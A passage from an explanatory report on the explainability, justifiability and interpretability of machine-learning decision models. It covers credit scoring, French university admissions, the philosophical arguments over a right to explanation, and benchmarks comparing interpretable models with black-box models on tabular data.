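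Martens and colleagues turn the violations into a score between zero and one, with a weight for each input. A simplified version for the reversed card shows the principle. With none, one or two defaults, a low or higher income, and a steady job or none, there are 12 possible applicants. Income and job together have four combinations, and in all four the bank refuses the applicant with no defaults and approves the one with two. Defaults therefore fail everywhere. Income and job never push a decision in the wrong direction. If the experts assign half the weight to defaults and a quarter to each of the others, the card's justifiability is

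$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.5$$

The original card scores 1. Martens and colleagues applied their metric to a case of credit scoring and a case of predicting which customers will leave a company (churn).

Such a score depends heavily on choices people make beforehand. Experts choose the weights, and if the score counts all possible applicants, combinations of traits that never occur influence it as much as common ones. Counting real applicants instead would fix the second problem. Another problem is that a card that approves everybody violates no monotonicity constraint. *On Cognitive Preferences* points out that such a model is very easy to understand but hardly justifiable, so the experts also need constraints that a model can meet only by using the relevant inputs.

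If a well-trained model keeps violating a constraint, the records may be biased, as with the guaranteed loans, or the experts may be wrong about borrowers. The metric measures how much the model and the experts disagree, but it can't determine which is right.

Checking for agreement with experts does not always require a white-box model. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) defines a counterexample as a pair of cases for which the model breaks the expected order. Anyone who can run the bank's model could enter the same applicant twice, once with no defaults and once with two, and compare the results. One counterexample proves a violation, but finding none in a thousand pairs is much weaker evidence that the model always keeps the order, since it may fail on applicants nobody tried.

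### Justifiability to the people involved

Non-experts may also want good reasons. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* focuses on the person who has to act on a prediction, such as a loan officer. Before she decides, she should understand why the system made the prediction and make sure that she agrees. She therefore judges whether the reasons are good enough.

Tajouri and colleagues use a loan application to distinguish explanation from justification. An explanation describes how a decision was made, and it succeeds if the recipient understands it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable, and it succeeds if the recipient can find those reasons legitimate, even when the result is unwelcome. In their example, the bank explains that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the instalments. The applicant may understand this and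 still ask who chose that level. To justify the decision, the bank would have to add that the threshold protects people from debts they cannot afford, that it is based on statistics and regulatory guidance, and that staff will review borderline cases.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes the same distinction with a comparison to courts. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the judge's brain activity or mood. A judge who consults an expert witness also cannot write only that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score from another company should meet the same standard. He concludes that weights and formulas are of little use to a rejected applicant.

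Tajouri and colleagues disagree with the earlier writers Hénin and Le Métayer, who require a justification to appeal to an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues also accept appeals to technical soundness, to values the recipient shares, or to whichever argument holds up best in an open discussion. They expect discussion to work best when the two sides' interests diverge.

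They apply this scheme to university admissions in France. Until 2017, a national system sometimes used lotteries to choose between equally good candidates for crowded courses, and the highest administrative court found that this had no legal basis. Parcoursup, which replaced that system in 2018, builds on a matching method that the mathematicians Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Universities supply the assessments of candidates, each using its own criteria. Some assess candidates by hand and others use local algorithms. A separate platform, Monmaster, handles master's courses.

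Official answers mostly don't address what rejected candidates ask. The help service explains the algorithm, while candidates want to know which courses they should apply for. When candidates complain on grounds of merit that a good student deserves a place, officials reply that the system complies with the law. Candidates would also like to talk to someone, but a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, so it sends standard replies.

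Some of those replies also hide the real grounds. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book in which Allouch and Espagno-Abadie write that regulations forbid universities to select master's candidates by grades, but a law programme director says that selection depends on grades anyway. The reply on Monmaster then describes the rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory", when those admitted were "excellent".

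Appeals and surveys give a rough measure of how well such justifications work. Candidates filed about 23,400 formal appeals in 2023, and 27% of students in a 2019 survey called Parcoursup unfair. Either number could reflect disappointment at losing a place rather than a bad justification. Tajouri and colleagues recommend dialogue between universities and candidates, but they have not tested whether it would persuade more people, and they concede that French universities are short of staff. Their case does show that people can still want reasons after a mechanism is published, because the matching method has been public for more than 60 years.

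It is also not enough for the recipient to accept a justification. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires nearby to support the local economy. Many people would accept that reason, but the company may really be using addresses to keep out poorer or ethnic-minority candidates. A justification can therefore fail because the recipient finds the reason bad, or because the reason is good but played no part in the decision. Detecting the second failure requires some knowledge of how the decision was made, so Górski's argument does not justify discarding technical explanation. Someone other than the bank, though not necessarily the applicant, must be able to check whether the stated reason was the real one.

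### Interpretability

Developers who repair a model and scientists who study it want to know what its parts do. This report calls that knowledge interpretability, though usage of this term varies more than usage of the terms for the other aims. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it more broadly as the ability to explain or give meaning in terms a human can understand, which is close to readability. In the narrower sense used here, a biologist can interpret the linear model with 10,000 gene measurements even though nobody can read the model as a whole.

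The natural measure is to predict what altering a part will do, and then to alter it. A developer who understands the loan scorecard can predict that cutting the points per default from 0.25 to 0.10 will lower the applicant's score from 0.65 to 0.35 and reverse the refusal. For the neural network, a developer might claim that one unit detects low incomes. The claim gains support if switching the unit off changes the scores of low earners and hardly anyone else, and it fails if no scores change or everyone's do.

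Knowing one part of a model can also mislead people about the whole. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a 2022 panel where the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez compared a large model to a mountain made of flat pieces. Someone who sees only one piece at a time may conclude that the ground is level. A successful test on one unit is therefore evidence about that unit, for the inputs the developer tried.

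According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, developers can use technical detail about a model, whereas doctors and patients often want assurance that it works reliably and that somebody has tested it properly. Doshi-Velez and her fellow panellist, the philosopher Boris Babic, both thought that people overvalue knowing how a model works as a source of trust. Babic compared models to prescription drugs, which patients take without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process.

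Complete interpretability does not make a decision justifiable. Suppose the bank adds a fifth line to the original scorecard, worth 0.15 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode. An applicant with one default, a low income and a steady job now scores 0.55 in that postcode and is refused, but would score 0.40 elsewhere and be accepted. Anyone who sees the card can tell exactly why the bank refused. The line may be statistically sound, if more people in that postcode have defaulted. But the refused applicant could reasonably reject their neighbours' debts as a reason when someone across the road with the same record was accepted.

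### Bias detection

Regulators, campaigners and the people a model affects may suspect it of bias, which can mean two things. The model may rely on wrong grounds, such as postcode, or it may produce unequal results, with more refusals or mistakes for one group than for another. Lipton notes that ordinary accuracy figures offer little assurance against racial discrimination, so demands for fairness often become demands for interpretable models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list detecting bias in the training data among the benefits of interpretability. Both points apply mainly to the first kind of bias.

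Anyone who reads the card will see the postcode line at once. Górski warns that apparently neutral data can act as proxies for race or gender, but to recognise the postcode as a proxy, the reader has to know who lives in the area. An investigator can also detect the postcode's effect without seeing the card, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. This method misses any proxy that the investigator doesn't think to vary.

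Unequal results are another matter, because they depend on the people who apply as well as on the model. Take a card with a single line that refuses everyone with an income under 1,200. It is as readable as a model can be, it agrees with the experts' view that a higher income never increases risk, and its one part has an obvious function. Now suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and that the bank lends to all of them for a trial period to see who repays:

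| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income under 1,200 (the card refuses) | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, people who repay | 150 | 400 |
| Income of 1,200 or more (the card approves) | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, people who default | 50 | 50 |

The card refuses 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Among people who would repay, it refuses 150 of 900 in group A (17%) and 400 of 850 in group B (47%). Nobody could learn this from the card, because group membership does not appear on it. The bank could not learn it from its ordinary records either, because a lender does not normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

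A different comparison gives the opposite result. Among the applicants the card approves, 6% of group A and 10% of group B default, so one could say the bank is more lenient towards group B. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the model determines which inequality matters, so an auditor has to decide that before measuring it.

This kind of audit works just as well on a secret model. If the bank keeps its card confidential but hands over its decisions, the repayments and each applicant's group, a regulator can still calculate all these percentages. To find out whether income, the postcode or group membership itself caused the difference, the regulator would need test applications or the card.

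Equal refusal rates can also hide decisions made on the wrong grounds. A card might penalise one postcode where mostly group A lives and another where mostly group B lives. The two groups' refusal rates could match exactly, but applicants in both postcodes would still have the same complaint as before.

The aims also differ in how much access to the model each one requires:

| Aim | Who mainly wants it | How to measure it | Access needed |
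|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Loan officers, applicants | Size of the model; readers' time and errors | The model in a form its readers can use |
| Justifiability: agreement with experts | Experts in the field, managers | Violated constraints, weighted by importance | The model for a full check; running it is enough to find a violation |
| Justifiability: acceptable reasons | Applicants, officers who must defend a decision | Whether recipients can accept the reasons, and whether the reasons are the real ones | The stated reasons, plus someone able to check them |
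| Interpretability | Developers, scientists | Predicted against actual effects of altering a part | The model's internals |
| Bias detection: wrong grounds | Regulators, applicants | Reading the inputs used; paired test cases | The model, or permission to run it |
| Bias detection: unequal results | Regulators, affected groups | Refusal and error rates by group | Decisions, outcomes and group membership |

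## Philosophical arguments over whether opacity is a problem

Some philosophers conclude that a model's opacity matters little as long as tests of its results turn out well. A regulator can measure a secret model's refusal rates without seeing the model, and a bank can test a neural network's accuracy without understanding it. Other philosophers think that institutions owe people an explanation, or that decisions get worse when nobody can explain them.

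### What people need explanations for

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain their scores. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it was unable to explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses her case to argue for a moral right to explanation, whatever the law says. She calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy". It covers having a say in an institution's rules, adapting one's behaviour to them, and contesting mistakes or unfairness. Her argument runs as follows:

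1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution that has power over them.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
3. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. Therefore people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The argument also applies to human bureaucracies. Vredenburgh's opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of.

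To contest a decision or influence a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know what generally leads to the result they want, such as what helps borrowers repay. A bank could provide both kinds of information without working out how its model reached a particular refusal.

Vredenburgh argues that without an employer's reasons for using a personality test, few rejected applicants would realise that there was anything to complain about. One might object that evidence of wrongdoing is enough, as in the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skill jobs that all involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. After a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone. Vredenburgh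 replies that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer.

The cost of explanations is a harder problem. A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, an accurate one may be too hard to understand, and writing a separate one for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free access to experts who help them apply it to their own case, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

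She supports this with an Australian programme that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the algorithm would assign them 500 in every fortnight and could treat benefits they correctly received while out of work as a debt. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of their own case.

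But somebody could state that averaging rule in a sentence, whereas a bank that uses a neural network may not know the network's rule either. Vredenburgh answers that developers can approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and she regards such explanations as possible and cheap. If the approximations are often wrong, this part of her argument fails. Her fallback is that, for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. She accepts more abstract explanations for decisions that distribute benefits, and claims no right when the stakes are low.

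Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, defend a similar right but base it on trust.

### Reasons that citizens can accept

The argument from public reason concerns the legitimacy of the authorities. Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The case against opaque models is then short:

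1. Authorities may exercise power over citizens only if they can give reasons that citizens can accept.
2. To give reasons for a decision, they must know its grounds.
3. If the model is opaque, they do not know its grounds.
4. Therefore they may not govern through opaque models.

Seth Lazar defends a related requirement of publicity. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

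The weak point in the argument is its claim that authorities must know the grounds of each decision. Suppose a tax office uses a neural network to choose which returns to inspect. Officials could say that it finds more unpaid tax than random inspections do, and that anyone can dispute the resulting bill. Many citizens could accept these reasons for using the network. A defender of the argument can reply that the network might be selecting returns by foreign-sounding surnames, a ground citizens could reasonably reject, and that the officials cannot rule this out. The strength of that reply depends on how well outsiders can test the network for bad grounds.

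Public reason also sets a higher standard than Vredenburgh does. It requires reasons that every citizen should find sufficient, while Vredenburgh asks only for the rule and some information about why it is appropriate.

### Whether other means would do

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific official decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level account of a whole automated system. Their case comes down to this:

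1. People have a right to explanations only if explanations are obtainable and are generally the best way to secure something important.
2. In each version, explanations are superfluous, impossible to obtain or inferior to some other way of securing the same thing.
3. Therefore there is generally no right to them.

One objection to a right to explanation is that its supporters demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies based on natural or social science.

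Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. The best objection is that rare cases can justify a general right if nobody can identify them in advance, and Kyle Behm could not have known whether his case was one of them.

A right to have a human decide the case afresh might help such people without any explanation, but it does not always work. Suppose the bank has wrongly recorded a second default for the loan applicant. A reviewer who trusts the record will refuse the loan again, whereas an applicant who learns that defaults counted against them will check the record and find the mistake. But the bank could also reveal the error without explaining the model, by sending all applicants their records. Such examples support Karlan and Kugelberg, though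 they do not cover cases where the record is right and the model relies on something it shouldn't.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan's target is interpretability as a requirement, whether or not anyone has a right to it. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her argument, which has two main premises:

1. Interpretability is valuable only as a means to other goals, such as fair and trustworthy AI.
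2. There may be other ways to reach those goals.
3. Therefore people should pursue the goals directly instead of treating interpretability as an end in itself.

Krishnan adds that the term is unclear, and that tracing the causes of a network's output would not justify the output anyway. Similarly, a person asked why they gave an answer does not describe their neurons firing.

Krishnan's second premise is more plausible for some goals than for others. An auditor can compare two groups' refusal rates without seeing the model, but may miss a bad reason for refusal that nobody thought to test for. Krishnan could reply that people who read a model can miss proxies too. Her argument works against a blanket demand for interpretability, but it does not show that any particular black box is acceptable. According to Pedeferri, she does not claim a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

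### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London thinks that medicine should treat black-box models the same way:

1. Doctors may rightly use a treatment that trials have shown to work, even if nobody knows why it works.
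2. Tests can likewise show that a black-box model makes accurate diagnoses or predictions.
3. A preference for less accurate models puts patients at risk.
4. Therefore doctors should not reject an accurate model merely because it is opaque.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients offset the risk. He also warns that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make a recurrence less likely, but trials eventually showed that this was false. London would restrict each model to the tasks on which it has passed such tests.

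Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem if it undermines a model's ability to generalise to new settings, or the decisions that clinicians and machines make together. The patterns a model has learned at one hospital may not hold at another with different scanners and patients, whereas a drug is chemically the same everywhere. London could answer the point about generalising by asking for tests in more hospitals, much as drug companies test a drug on more kinds of patient.

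The point about joint decisions is harder to answer, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, build their reply to London on it:

1. The purpose of medical AI is to improve patients' health.
2. Its effect on health depends on how doctors and patients respond to its output, as well as on its accuracy.
3. In some cases they respond better to a model they can interpret.
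4. Therefore a less accurate but interpretable model is sometimes better for patients.

Their main evidence is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would produce better results. This aversion is most common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

An invented example shows how much doctors' willingness to act on a model's alarms could matter. A black box detects cancer in 95 of 100 patients whose doctors would otherwise miss it, and an interpretable model detects it in 90. If doctors act on 80% of the black box's alarms and 90% of the interpretable model's, 76 patients get treatment with the black box and 81 with the interpretable model. The black box would get more patients treated only if doctors acted on more than about 85% of its alarms.

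London's supporters could say that doctors should learn to overcome this aversion. Hatherley and colleagues reply that even if the preference is a prejudice, designers have reason to build systems that doctors will use. A more serious worry is that a clear explanation might also persuade doctors to act on a wrong output. Hatherley and colleagues claim an advantage only in some cases, so this worry limits their conclusion but doesn't refute it. They also doubt, citing Rudin, that interpretability has to reduce accuracy.

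The two sides disagree less than the talk of lethal prejudice suggests, because London also wants trials that measure what happens to patients. The remaining question is what to do until such trials exist. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

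### Human minds as black boxes

People are not very transparent either. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points out that experts in many fields decide well but often explain their decisions with rationalisations they produce afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, likewise observe that people are often wrong about their own motives. They suspect a double standard:

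1. Human decision-makers are opaque, even to themselves.
2. Society accepts their decisions if they can give ordinary reasons, without inspecting their brains.
3. Nothing about algorithms justifies a stricter standard.
4. Therefore society should accept reasons of the same kind for an algorithm's decisions.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli puts humans in the same class as deep neural networks. In principle, one can describe every operation in either, but nobody can follow how the parts combine to produce a decision. People ordinarily explain human decisions by citing beliefs and desires instead. For example, they might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was remorseful.

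Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli argues that explanations of this kind are often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided that they match what the system does.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations. Several differences between algorithms and people could support this view. A loan officer usually makes familiar kinds of mistakes, while a network can fail on cases that no person would find difficult. A prejudiced officer might decide 300 applications a year, but a single model with the same flaw could decide 300,000. Developers can also alter a model and run it again on the same case, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Vredenburgh thinks that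 explanations are easier to produce for algorithms, so algorithms should face requirements at least as strict as those for people.

Scale also helps the case for opaque models, since an auditor can get much better statistics from 300,000 decisions than from 300. The double-standard objection works against anyone who rejects a model solely because it is opaque. But it doesn't show that the standard for humans is high enough, and the same premises could support stricter checks on loan officers.

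### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, start from a distinction in the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is one that moved someone to act. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on it. In their example, John fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. This reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

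Babic and colleagues think that LIME and SHAP promise motivating reasons but deliver neither kind. The formula that LIME fits around one applicant does not hold for another, so it does not reveal how the model works. Nor does the fitting procedure reliably track whether a factor is a morally good reason. Babic and colleagues favour white-box models where developers can build them, but doubt that this is practical for images, text or large health records. For those, they propose justification, which here means an acceptable ethical case for how a model's use distributes expected benefits and harms. Their argument is roughly this:

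1. Whether a decision is acceptable depends on the normative reasons for it, not on what caused it.
2. People can identify and assess those reasons without understanding the model.
3. Trust does not require understanding.
4. Therefore people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

To support the first premise, they describe how US federal appeal courts work. An appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The appeal judge does not investigate whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is secretly biased towards the police.

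To support the third, they return to Babic's comparison of models with prescription drugs. Scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors. That trust would disappear if the public believed that regulators did not care about patients' safety.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that manages the queue for donated organs. It weighs legitimate factors appropriately but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone can understand this algorithm, and people who do will trust it less.

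In their main example, Tom needs a kidney and wants to know why an algorithm placed him low in the queue. A list of SHAP values would not give him a morally satisfying answer. A justification would be based on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. It might also include a rule that race must never count, whatever the consequences.

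Suppose that, in a list of 100 patients, the first 50 are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The other 50 are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and include Tom in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. One possible defence is that the hospital drew lots, so everyone had the same chance. Babic and colleagues do not settle whether a fair procedure or a fair outcome matters more in general. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for donated organs in ordinary circumstances.

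They do not want to automate justification, because facts alone cannot determine which moral principle should take priority. They also would not require a justification for every decision. Individual trades by a financial algorithm would not need one, sensitive decisions about scarce resources should come with one, and people could apply for one in intermediate cases.

### Checking a model that nobody understands

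One question is whether anyone can establish that a model is reliable and justifiable without knowing what it relies on. Reliability is easier to check than justifiability. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) treats trust as the expectation that a model will fulfil a specific contract, such as reaching a certain accuracy on certain patients. Shen argues that being able to run the model at will is necessary and sufficient for judging whether it will do so, and that interpretability is neither. A hospital can try as many cases as it likes, and with the settings fixed, the same input always gives the same output. But Shen admits that interpretability can provide assurance with less data, and that it helps when people have not fully specified what they expect.

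For example, nobody would think to specify that driving a red sports car should not affect a patient's chance of getting an organ. Suppose a neural network contains a hidden rule that lowers these drivers' chances, and 100 of 10,000 patients drive such cars. If other patients have a 50% chance of an organ, about 45 of the drivers will get one instead of 50. Chance alone produces a shortfall at least that large nearly one time in five, so an auditor who compared the two groups would see nothing unusual. Testing pairs of patients who differ only in their cars would expose the rule if someone thought of cars, whereas any reader could see it on a published scorecard.

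Babic and colleagues use this example to show that understanding an algorithm can reduce trust in it when the algorithm doesn't deserve that trust. If the same algorithm were opaque, patients would go on trusting it. People can trust things they don't understand, such as paracetamol, but that doesn't show whether their trust is justified.

Checking outcomes can do much to show whether decisions are justified. If a hospital claimed it had drawn lots for Tom's queue, the order would be strong evidence against the claim, since a random draw puts all 50 White patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Babic and colleagues also imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. White patients may be sicker, or the hospital may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients. Doctors could find out which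 by examining a sample of the people it refused, without needing to understand any model.

Outcomes are less informative about why a single decision was made. The hospital might tell Tom that younger patients can wait longer, which could be a good reason even if the model ranked him low because of his address. Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can invent justifications, but they value requiring a justification because it forces decision-makers to state something that others can challenge. They also concede that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so the actual cause of a decision matters at least when that cause is corrupt. A court can look for a bribe in bank records, but finding the equivalent in a neural network requires discovering which inputs change its output.

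A hospital can prevent its model from basing decisions on some bad grounds without understanding how the model works. If the model never receives patients' race or the cars they own, it cannot use them directly. Withholding information works fairly well when the inputs are a short table, although proxies such as postcodes can still reveal some of what was withheld. It works less well for scans or doctors' notes, which contain more information than anyone can list.

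Justified trust therefore requires more than a record of good results but less than a full understanding of the model. It is possible to establish that a network ignores car colour without following every weight, but someone has to know roughly which facts the network relies on, at least when relying on a bad one would wrong a few people without affecting the overall figures. The conclusion of Babic and colleagues is safest where mistakes soon become visible and each affected group is large enough to show up in the data.

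### Facts and values in these disputes

Several premises in this debate are empirical. London's argument matters in practice only where a black box is more accurate than the best interpretable model, and benchmarks can test whether it is. Hatherley and colleagues' reply depends on what doctors do with each kind of model, which researchers could study by randomly assigning doctors to use one or the other and comparing their patients' health.

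Researchers could also test Vredenburgh's claim that explanations protect people better than the alternatives. A lender could offer all refused applicants an appeal, give a randomly chosen half an explanation as well, and count how many wrong refusals each half gets overturned. If the numbers were equal, explanations would be unnecessary in that setting, as Karlan and Kugelberg suspect. A large difference would count against their view.

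Findings about the effects of explanations would not refute the premise that authorities must give citizens acceptable reasons, because that premise is about legitimacy. Babic and colleagues suggest that a hospital can show respect for a person it has refused treatment by justifying the refusal, even if the justification changes nothing. Someone who agrees will want the hospital to give reasons whether or not any appeal succeeds. The choice between fair procedures and fair outcomes in Tom's queue is also a question of values.

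Some disputes about opacity involve both facts and values. Experiments could establish whether a network's mistakes are harder to foresee than a loan officer's, but not how much extra caution that warrants. Similarly, a trial could show that a black box saved two more patients in every thousand than an interpretable model did, but people would still disagree about whether the hospital should give up those two lives to be able to explain its decisions to everyone else.

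## Accuracy comparisons on tables of data

A hospital or bank has to choose between accuracy and explanation only if a black box predicts better than the best white-box model it could build. Deep neural networks are clearly more accurate than simpler methods on images. But credit files and medical records are tables in which each column already means something, and on such data black boxes are often only slightly more accurate than white-box models, and sometimes no more accurate.

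### The DARPA chart

The best-known picture of the trade-off is a chart in DARPA's call for proposals for its explainable AI programme, which shows predictive performance falling as explainability rises. Rudin calls it fictional. DARPA used no data to draw it, and neither axis has a scale. Drawing it properly would require choosing which algorithms to compare, and Rudin doubts that it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She adds that anyone can produce an artificial trade-off by removing parts of an accurate model.

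The chart also assumes that the data stay the same while the algorithms vary. In practice, analysts use a model's results to find and fix faults in the data, then train again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The data included cable accounts going back to the 1890s, free-text repair tickets and manhole inspections. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The significant gains came when the team interpreted the results, corrected the dataset and discovered false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models they found were sparse, with a few meaningful inputs.

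This is one project, described by a participant who gives no figure for the gains. A post-hoc explanation of a black box might also have exposed some of the same faults. But the project shows how readability could raise accuracy in a way that tests on fixed data would not measure.

When Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, she means only that there isn't *necessarily* one, especially for tables with meaningful inputs. A single dataset on which a white-box model does as well as any black box would prove her right. Finding out how often that happens, and how much accuracy is lost when it doesn't, requires benchmarks that run many models on many datasets.

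### Small losses on most datasets, large ones on a few

In a 2022 benchmark, researchers trained white-box and black-box models on 90 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The white-box models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions (linear models for yes-or-no outcomes), with at most seven end points, rules or weights. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between two groups of cases. Trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 of these elements also counted as black boxes.

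The researchers held back a quarter of each dataset for testing and scored the models mainly by F1, which combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. Suppose 160 borrowers default, and a model flags 100 people, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62.

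The best black box beat the best white-box model on 62 of the 90 datasets. The difference was small on most datasets, but each type of model was far ahead on a few. The black box's advantage tended to be larger where a straight line separated the two outcomes poorly, and smaller where many inputs were irrelevant.

The design slightly favours the black boxes. The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, choosing from up to six black boxes but only three white-box models, so the black boxes had more chances of a lucky result. The limit of seven is also strict. A 12-line scorecard, which a loan officer could easily read, would have counted as neither kind. On the other hand, the benchmark left out boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones), which are often the strongest black boxes on tables.

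The researchers also trained white-box models to imitate the best black box's predictions. On average, these surrogate models did slightly better than white-box models trained on the true outcomes, mainly on datasets where the black box outperformed white-box models. This may be because the black box had filtered out outliers. A bank could therefore use a black box during development and still give its loan officers a model they can read.

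Additive models are a tougher test of the supposed trade-off than linear models, because their curves can follow patterns that a straight line misses. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. This means that black-box models are not always more accurate, though additive models could still be slightly less accurate on average.

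*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reproduces figures for the explainable boosting machine from the documentation of the InterpretML package. Each figure is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. At predicting high incomes, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.928 and boosted trees 0.927. Both scored 0.981 at detecting card fraud. On heart disease, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.898, plain logistic regression 0.895 and boosted trees 0.851. Three datasets chosen for a package's own documentation are weak evidence about tables in general, but boosted trees, the more complex model, did worse on one of them.

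### Choosing among white-box models

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Their results show how much the choice of white-box method matters, but not how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box, because they tested no black boxes. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, the explainable boosting machine ranked first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the explainable boosting machine led slightly and one very simple method did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking.

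Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which of two methods would do better from a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and how well a single input separates the outcomes. This worked for numerical predictions but mostly failed for yes-or-no outcomes. In the 90-dataset benchmark, five characteristics correlated with the black boxes' lead, but they were not tested as predictors of the lead on new datasets. For now, a bank that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a white-box model has to train both kinds on its own records. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

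Some white-box models also take much longer to train. An ordinary tree program picks one question at a time and does not go back to reconsider, so it may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Rudin prefers programs that search for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds an end point to a tree only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible tree would take far too long, so these programs rely on theorems that rule out most trees in advance. In Billa and colleagues' tests, one such program produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method with nearly the same accuracy, but it took about 100 times as long. Rudin thinks the extra time is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because the harm from a flawed model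 outweighs the expense of computing.

### Seven datasets compared

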